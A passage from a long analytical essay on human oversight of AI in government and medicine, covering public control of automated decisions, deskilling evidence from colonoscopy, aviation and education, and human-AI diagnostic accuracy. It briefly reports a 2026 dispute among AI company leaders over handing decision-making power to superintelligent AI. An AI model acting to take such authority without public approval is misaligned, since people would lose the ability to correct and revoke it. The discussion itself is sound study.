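European data protection law already includes something close to such a right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The deepest argument for the right appeals to dignity and equality. A human judge knows that they could one day be a defendant. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) cites an argument by Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that equality requires this kind of reversibility between those who judge and those they judge, whatever its effect on outcomes. If that is right, no gain in accuracy would justify replacing the judge with a machine. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) adds that decisions about people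 involve special emotional and moral considerations, which those who would replace flawed humans with machines overlook.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none justifies it. The grounds are accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and harm to society at large. Huq would usually give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, to protect them against unfair procedures, invasions of privacy and discrimination. Huq also finds the contrast between human and machine decisions less sharp than it seems, because people are involved in both and the dispute is about when they take part.

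The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, and wants the law to find other ways to foster human agency.

Huq gives an example of how preferring human judgement can lead to worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city returned to human judgement and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. This doesn't mean residents should have had no say. The city could have asked them which neighbourhoods should come first and shown them how often each method found a bad pipe, so that they knew what they would lose by rejecting the tool.

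Huq is persuasive about routine decisions, since few people lose any dignity when a machine calculates a parking fine. The argument from dignity is much stronger when a decision requires moral judgement about a person, such as whether to show mercy in sentencing. Huq's account is compatible with this because it limits machine decisions to high-volume matters with enough past data, which excludes much of what courts now decide at trial.

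A public may also choose to have humans make decisions even if no universal principle requires it. Shany (2023) examines how lawmakers and campaigners have justified new human rights, and lists broad political support among the criteria, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. If voters want a person to decide their asylum claims and accept the cost and delays, that is a good reason for the government to provide one.

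### Officials are unelected too

A sceptic could point out that nobody votes for the clerk who refuses a benefit claim, or for most of the people who write the agency's rules, so it seems unfair to demand more of software.

The clerk, however, is part of a chain of authority that leads back to voters. A law created the clerk's agency, an elected government oversees it, and voters can replace that government. Lazar asks for an "audit trail" that shows who made a decision, who authorised them to make it, and so on back to the people. Software often breaks this chain, for example when a contractor fills gaps in a statute while turning it into code. Lazar also describes how governments left much of the enforcement of online copyright to digital platforms, which avoid liability if they promptly remove pirated material. Removing too much is cheaper for a platform than removing too little, so its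 filters apply stricter rules than the law requires.

Good intentions don't make up for a lack of democratic authorization. *Public Conception of Political Authority* argues that officials have legitimate authority when they act "in our name" rather than "for us", which requires their rules to reflect the citizens' perspective. A well-meaning software company that improves the benefits rules without asking anyone is at best acting for the public, not in its name.

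The sceptic is still right that legitimacy doesn't require a human to approve every decision. If a legislature approves the rules, an agency confirms that the code follows them, and courts can hear appeals, a program can have as secure a place in the chain as a clerk. But the public must also control those who write the rules, and that control can weaken even when a law demands human oversight. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the EU's AI Act risks shifting regulatory power to private actors by relying heavily on technical standards.

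Companies sometimes try to gain legitimacy by imitating public institutions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts. Such procedures can make those decisions less arbitrary, but they can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

### Whether a human makes decisions seem legitimate

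Experiments suggest that people care about human involvement. In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) report an online experiment with 572 participants that compared EU decisions made by politicians, by an AI system alone, and by politicians and AI together. Participants considered the existing arrangement, with politicians alone, the most open to citizens' participation, but they rated the mixed arrangement just as highly on the quality of the process and its results. They tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

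In two experiments that Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), people judged proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing or a decision that was easier to interpret, and in some circumstances an AI judge that offered these seemed no less fair than a human. This suggests that part of what people want from a human judge is a hearing and reasons, which the law could require of both human and AI judges.

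These studies measure *perceived* legitimacy, and Abiri likewise defines legitimacy as the widespread belief among those subject to power that it is rightfully exercised. This belief is useful because people comply more readily with authorities they consider proper. But people can be mistaken about who is in control. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research by Naomi Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. Laux warns that this trust is misplaced if the human's oversight doesn't work.

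An agency could therefore make its decisions seem more legitimate by adding a person who does nothing. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for a process in which people think a human is meaningfully involved but a machine has full control. Such a process deprives the affected person of a fair chance to contest the decision, since they don't know what they are contesting. It also harms the public, which can't debate whether to automate a service if it doesn't know the service has been automated. If people feel reassured by a reviewer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the reviewer gives them any control.

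### Green's survey of oversight policies

Many governments have adopted policies that invite this kind of false reassurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than usual, to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

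| What the policy emphasises | Number of policies | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Preserving human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the policies defines "meaningful" precisely, and its usual components rarely improve decisions or are very hard to achieve |

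Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

The other flaw, which follows from the first, is that the promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS but allowed judges to consult its scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and the score didn't determine the outcome. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use them if they can't. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm's precision, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Such policies also shift blame from agency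 leaders to front-line staff.

Even perfect reviewers wouldn't remove the second flaw. If a community objects to police tracking its members' faces because nobody gave the police permission to do so, a reviewer who corrects every false match only makes the tracking more effective.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify the system in writing, explaining why this use shouldn't be banned outright, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would also need experimental evidence that the proposed reviewers improve decisions, ideally from tests on lay people and then on practitioners. The agency would then publish this justification, and couldn't use the system until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in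 Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at an open meeting and obtain the city council's approval.

This puts the public over the loop, where it can reject a system entirely. But councillors can approve a long report without reading it, and voters can reject a useful tool. Requiring the evidence before the vote should reduce both risks. Green's proposal also focuses on the decision to adopt a system, though many systems change a lot afterwards.

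### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued about a much larger transfer of authority. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said humans should stay in charge, but did not name Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

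Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Axios stood by the report that prompted his response.

The distinction is useful in extreme cases. A passenger who lets a car choose the lane hasn't given up any political authority. But many public uses of AI fall on both sides. Lazar defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. A program that processes benefit claims is completing individual tasks, but it is also implementing and enforcing the rules of the welfare system for everyone who depends on that system. If it fills gaps in those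 rules, it also helps to settle them. A legislature could hand over a good deal of government to AI in this way without voting to do so.

"Keeping humans in charge" also offers limited reassurance because it doesn't specify which humans. Voters didn't elect any of these executives. If a handful of them decided what a superintelligent system should aim for, humans would be in charge without the public controlling that decision.

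### Public control over the loop

Democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, on the assumption that people in power may be incompetent or have bad motives. Laux applies this idea to the humans who oversee AI and derives six principles for designing oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

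An elected body should set the system's goals, including how many cheats it may miss to avoid one false accusation. A panel of lay people, perhaps chosen by lot like a jury, could examine how the system is working and report in public. Neither group needs to read code, but both need expert advisers who don't work for the agency or its supplier. Bodies that already have public responsibilities should also have a say before the launch. Utah's medical board complained that it had no say before the state began using AI to renew prescriptions.

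These overseers need information about the whole system more than they need individual files. Abiri recommends a public rulebook in plain language, a log of changes and statements of reasons. The overseers should also see error rates for different groups, the results of appeals and the contract with the supplier. An agency may have good reason to hide from the public the exact signs that trigger a fraud investigation, but it can show them to a committee in confidence.

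The affected person needs to be able to appeal to someone independent who has the file and the power to reverse the decision. Abiri adds that appeals should have published timelines, and that remedies should correct the rule as well as the outcome. In Michigan, a claimant's successful challenge to the averaging of their wages should have led the agency to recheck everyone accused under the same rule. The public should decide whether a human must hear the appeal, but a human hearing is a sensible default while so many people distrust a machine that decides alone.

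Finally, the system's authority should expire on a fixed date unless the elected body renews it. Supporters then have to show that the system still deserves approval, instead of critics having to assemble a majority to end it. But if a supplier updates its model every month, a council that votes every four years approves only one version in 48. Any change to the system's goals, data sources or range of decisions should therefore require an earlier vote.

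### What can end and what must remain

The public can decide to stop requiring human approval of each decision. After an open debate, a legislature might let a program settle small benefit claims with no official involved, and those decisions would be as legitimate as a clerk's. A low error rate is a good argument for voting that way, but the agency shouldn't use it to justify removing human approval without a vote. Voters may also keep human approval for decisions that a machine makes better, as long as they respect the rights of the people affected.

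The public must keep the power to revoke the system's authority, however well the system performs. If today's voters gave up that power permanently, the system would govern later generations who had never agreed to it and couldn't object. Constitutions and independent central banks also constrain future voters, but people can amend a constitution or change a central bank's mandate. A public that keeps this power may use it badly, as Flint arguably did, but it can also reverse its mistake.

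A government can use its legal power to revoke an AI system's authority only if it owns its data, has the right to leave its contract, and has another way to do the work. If an agency has relied on a program to assess claims for 20 years and its staff can no longer assess them without it, a vote to switch it off would also stop payments to claimants.

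## Oversight to preserve human skill

If an agency's staff can no longer assess benefit claims, the agency can't stop relying on its software, check whether the software's decisions are sound, or teach new recruits to assess claims. Preserving skill is therefore a reason to keep people doing some of the work, even if doing so doesn't improve current decisions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which observed that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. A practiced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years just watching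 the controls may be a novice again. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so they require more skill than normal.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have them.

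The argument for preserving human skill gets stronger as the machine improves. Suppose a clerk handles 20 claims a day and works through a claim unaided only when the software fails. A 10 percent failure rate gives the clerk two claims a day to practise on, but a 0.1 percent rate gives only one about every ten weeks, and that claim will probably be unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

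### Three uses for a retained skill

The most obvious use of human skill is taking over in an outage, which requires people who can do the whole task immediately and at full volume. This skill matters most for systems that have to keep running but fail slowly enough for a person to respond. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. Skill isn't always enough, because someone who takes over suddenly has no time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive up to half an hour before taking over to do this.

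People also need skill to judge the AI's work. They can work slowly and check only a few cases, but they have to know what a good answer looks like. In the review formula, this skill affects the detection rate. They also need it for questions that don't come up when checking single cases, such as whether Michigan should have been averaging wages at all.

The last use is training successors. A teacher has to be able to do the work to demonstrate it and correct mistakes, and trainees need cases to learn on. AI is likely to take over the easy cases first, and beginners usually start with those. A basic skill can also be worth teaching because harder ones depend on it. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, tells airlines in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) to treat manual flight as the foundation for other technical flying skills.

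### What happened to colonoscopists in Poland

Much of the recent debate concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

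In the three months before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after a lucky period. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the decline, but the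 average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost unchanged. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

### The evidence since

A Norwegian trial has since tested the same worry. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is a less established measure than the adenoma rate. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced doctors did significantly worse after they stopped using AI.

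The trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period could have been anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher than before it. The estimated fall in Poland was 31 percent. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and by then they had about a year and a half more experience, which could have hidden a loss.

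*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies in rooms with and without AI at one Japanese centre over three years. Detection without AI didn't decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter responding to the study, accepts that skill loss may be less of a problem there but notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, even doctors who keep their skill may use it less well when the AI is on.

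| Study | When the doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, Poland | On AI-free days, in the first months after its introduction | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway | After the AI had been removed | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after. Neither change significant after adjustment |
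| Okumura and colleagues, Japan | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other days. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspected that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and motivated without it. Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If the loss is mainly of attention, doctors might recover after a few weeks without AI, but patients examined in the first days of an outage would still be worse off.

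### What pilots forget

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots could mostly still read their instruments and handle the controls, although only two ever practised with all the aids off. They did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed that test without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, all but one pilot followed the false reading until the stall warning went off.

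The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it doesn't prove that automation caused these errors. But the same pattern appeared in a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots stopped flying altogether for four months. They kept their control skills if they had learned them well, but their memory for procedures and mental calculation got significantly worse. However, *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, concluded that automation does erode fine-motor flying skill.

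### Learning with generative AI

These doctors and pilots learned their work before they relied on automation, but students who have AI from the start may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes.

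The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but when its users took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and largely avoided the drop in exam scores, though its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect in adults. They asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who couldn't. Developers who asked the AI about concepts did better than those who had it write the code. Both studies tested people soon after a short period of learning, so they don't show what happens over a whole training programme.

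### Why approving outputs isn't practice

Someone who approves an AI's outputs is in much the same position as the students with the ordinary chatbot. They read a finished answer and decide whether it looks right, but if they took over, they would have to produce the answer themselves. Bainbridge noted that making operators keep a written log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

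The pilots are a better test, because overseeing a computer was already part of their job. Standard procedure requires airline crews to check the flight computer's work against charts and their own rough calculations. The pilots in the simulator had spent most of their careers in aircraft with such computers, and most still navigated badly without one. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time on autopilot, but only 7 percent of the time when flying by hand without aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This is only suggestive, because the study had just 16 pilots and weaker navigators may daydream more. Casner and colleagues think closer monitoring might preserve the skill, but they question whether people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

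To preserve skill, people need to do some of the work without the AI. Requiring a person to approve the AI's answers may preserve some skill if the reviewer works out each case before looking at the AI's answer. Otherwise, a hospital could require a doctor's signature on every AI diagnosis, and its doctors could still lose the ability to diagnose on their own.

### Designing the practice

In an outage, the work falls to whoever is on duty, so everyone who might have to take over needs practice. A hospital that relies on two keen staff members to maintain the skill will have trouble when both are away. The hospital also has to schedule the practice, because busy people rarely choose the slower method. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Some workers would welcome this. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from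 switching to manual control.

Regulators disagree about how much pilots should practise flying by hand. The FAA encourages it when conditions permit, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival, but warns against quotas of hours that lack scientific support. The European regulator, EASA, agrees in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that continuous automation doesn't maintain manual skill, but wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights. A reasonable compromise is to schedule regular practice sessions and let the person in charge postpone one in bad conditions. The sessions should include thinking skills more often than manual skills, because thinking skills fade faster.

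But time without AI may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without it and still found fewer adenomas. In those examinations, they had no AI to show them what they had missed, and Bainbridge's account of how people learn suggests that this feedback matters. Withholding the AI's answer until people have decided would let them learn from the cases where their answer and the AI's differ. It also helps keep reviewers independent of the AI.

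When the AI's answer is withheld at first, people may try less hard because they know help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Some sessions should therefore have no AI at all, as in a real outage.

Efforts to preserve skill should put trainees before experts, because trainees have yet to learn what experts only need to maintain. Pedersen and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for colonoscopy, where they would give AI to trainees and early-career doctors first. In their trial, AI raised the inexperienced group's detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 percent and had no measurable benefit for the experienced group. Their advice is good for today's patients, but everyone in the inexperienced group had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the trial doesn't show how AI affects complete beginners.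 Withholding the AI's answer until the trainee has looked would help here too, because the trainee would practice finding problems and the patient would still get the AI's help.

Finally, the organisation should measure how well people work unaided, starting before it introduces the AI. Self-assessment is unreliable. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots thought they were still highly skilled, but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. Comparing people with and without AI after its introduction can also mislead. In Poland, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI and 22.4 percent without, so comparing only the later figures would show a benefit from AI and miss the decline in unaided performance.

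Managers should use these measurements to plan training, not to punish people. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a trade-press report, lists fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the causes of skill loss. A pilot who expects a reprimand for an untidy approach is likely to leave the autopilot on and so get less practice flying by hand.

### Who pays for the practice

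The most serious objection is that practicing without AI on real cases gives some people worse decisions. The colonoscopy figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose AI accounts for the whole gap between 31.9 and 39.5 percent. If inexperienced doctors do one examination in ten without it, they will miss polyps in about 8 more patients per 1,000. Suppose also that this practice prevents a 6-point fall in unaided detection, as large as Poland's. It would then help about 60 patients per 1,000 examined during an outage. On these numbers, the benefit during outages makes up for the missed polyps only if the AI is unavailable for at least about 13 percent of examinations, and few clinics would keep a system that failed so often.

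The estimate mixes different doctors and different measures, but the gap is so large that outages alone probably can't justify this much unaided work by inexperienced doctors. The main justification would have to be the need to judge the AI and train successors. Patients may lose less when experienced doctors work unaided, since AI gave those doctors no measurable benefit in Norway. However, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI helped doctors whatever their skill. Unaided practice is much easier to justify in aviation, because a slightly untidy approach in clear weather harms nobody and a crew that can't cope with a rare failure may lose the aircraft.

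Organisations can make practice less risky by using cases where mistakes hurt nobody. For work done mainly from files or images, closed cases are a very good substitute for live ones. A benefits officer can decide last year's claims, and a radiologist can read old scans whose outcomes are known. This also gives better feedback than most live work. Colonoscopy is harder to simulate because the doctor has to steer the camera as well as interpret the picture.

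Even realistic simulation has limits. Bainbridge thought simple simulators were good enough for teaching the basic behaviour of a process, but that training fast reactions required an accurate and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. In the 747 experiment, pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings during recurrent training handled the failures no better than the other pilots, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures. Simulation can probably replace most practice on real cases, but occasional live sessions are still useful for checking whether skills learned in simulation transfer.

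### Skills worth losing

People have also been right to give up many skills. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and this hasn't made bridges worse. Preserving every skill that AI replaces would waste a lot of time and, where AI is better, harm a lot of people. The three uses help separate the skills worth keeping from those that aren't. An engineer can replace a broken calculator, check its results by other means, and learn structural engineering without a slide rule.

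An organisation can easily misjudge whether it still needs a skill, because the need can return. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and restored the requirement in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS. The Navy could do this because people who knew the method were still around to teach it. An organisation that lets most of its staff give up a skill should therefore keep a few practitioners and good teaching materials for some years.

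### When the practice can end

Unaided practice of a skill can end when there is no plausible need for it as a fallback, for judging the AI or for training successors. The organisation should check this for each skill separately. For example, doctors might stop practising how to detect small polyps but keep practising how to steer the camera.

The fallback condition holds if the work can safely wait until the system returns, or if a second system that won't fail for the same reason can take over. A drill can test this. The judgement condition holds if something else can check the AI's work, including the rules it follows, at least as well as people who know how to do the job, and without their help. The successor condition holds if nobody needs to learn the skill for its own sake or as a step towards another one. This last condition is probably the hardest to establish, because experts often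 don't know which parts of their early training made them good.

As an AI improves, people step in less often, so their skills are more likely to fade. They may also need those skills less, particularly if AI systems become good at checking one another. But even an accurate AI can become unavailable because of a power cut, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy. A hospital may be less prepared for a week-long outage once its AI is nearly perfect than it was when the AI made more mistakes.

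## Whether human review helps when the AI makes fewer errors

Many organisations now ask people to check an AI that makes fewer mistakes than they do. In experiments, this review has sometimes reduced errors and sometimes added to them. The reviewer's accuracy matters, but knowing when to disagree with the AI seems to matter more.

### Better than the best of either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. It used two standards for the pairs. *Augmentation* means that people do better with the AI than without it. *Synergy* means that the pair does better than either does alone. If a doctor alone is right in 70 percent of cases, an AI alone in 85 percent and the two together in 80 percent, the pair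 shows augmentation but not synergy, because the AI would have made fewer errors without the doctor.

On average, human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. When people were more accurate than the AI, the pairs outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

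In two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same screen layout and pool of participants, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so the pair did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, because few of the experiments measured that ability directly.

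Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output, two popular remedies, made no significant difference. The type of task mattered. Human-AI pairs showed a loss on decisions, where people choose from fixed options, and did better on creative work such as writing, though the gain there was small enough to be due to chance.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind the average. The standard is also slightly harsh, because whichever party did better in an experiment may have been a little lucky. A more important limitation is that the experiments ended in mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more reviewers now check AI that outperforms them, the situation in which the pooled result was a loss in performance.

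### Advising a person and being checked by one

In more than 95 percent of the experimental systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Under human oversight, the AI often makes the decision instead, and a person can override it.

AI advice is worth having if people decide better with it than without it. If the aim is accuracy, human review of an AI is worth having only when the final decisions are better than the AI's would have been. A hospital can't justify having doctors review the AI by showing that "doctors improved by 10 points with AI", because that result compares them with doctors working without AI, not with the AI working alone.

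People may also behave differently when they review an AI's work than when they take its advice. A radiologist with AI advice still reads the whole scan, while a reviewer may have only a minute to approve a finished report. That reviewer will probably catch fewer errors, but may also change fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Advice experiments could therefore overstate or understate how much review helps. They're still a rough guide if the researchers report how often the final answer was right in two separate groups of cases, those the AI got right and those it got wrong.

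Many recent medical experiments have tested AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 relevant studies and concluded that such tools improve clinicians' decisions in some cases but not others. One of the clearer successes is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 simulated consultations without AI (65 percent) and in 105 of 140 with it (75 percent). The AI clearly helped the doctors, but these figures don't show whether the doctors and AI together did better than the AI would have done alone.

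### Doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI

A few trials have compared people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with ordinary reference material scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the physicians who worked without it, so the physicians who could use it gained little of its advantage.

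Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to recover some of that loss with a better procedure. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who worked this way scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent. The difference between the pairs and the AI alone wasn't statistically significant, so the trial gives no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI's score and doesn't show that they lowered it.

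Studies from 2026 mostly compare doctors and AI working separately. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested MIRA, an agent that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and arranges treatment inside a replica of a hospital's record system. MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8 percent of 311 cases drawn from real emergency patients. Four board-certified physicians, given the same cases and tools, were right 78.1 percent of the time. A second group, mostly residents, was right 71.1 percent of the time.

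These totals don't show what would happen if a physician reviewed MIRA's diagnoses, but the published statistics give some indication. MIRA missed 38 cases and the board-certified physicians missed 68. The exact P value for the difference, 0.000287, implies that the physicians were right in 18 of the cases MIRA missed and wrong in 48 that it got right. MIRA was therefore right in 73 percent of the 66 cases where only one of them was. A less accurate reviewer could still have helped a good deal, but could have done even more damage. A physician who somehow overrode MIRA only when it was wrong would have cut its errors from 38 to 20, while one who overrode it at every disagreement would have raised them to 68.

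Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a larger lead over doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, which Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary and has to request each further finding from a "gatekeeper" model. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of physicians who decide together what to ask next. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, it identified the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases. Physicians identified it in 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

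The physicians worked without the specialist colleagues they might consult about such a case, so the comparison probably understates what a hospital can do. It also doesn't measure the effect of human review. Microsoft plans a hospital study comparing MAI-DxO's assessments with physicians' independent ones, which would again show which is more accurate but not what happens when one checks the other.

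The gap is smaller with real emergency-room records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) explains that the model and the two experienced physicians worked from the same records. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes an advantage of reviewing at the bedside, where a doctor can see things the record may not contain, such as the patient turning grey.

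### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In the most encouraging study, researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament in MRI scans of 200 knees. Each clinician read every scan in two rounds, two weeks apart, one with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and one without. The researchers randomized which round came first.

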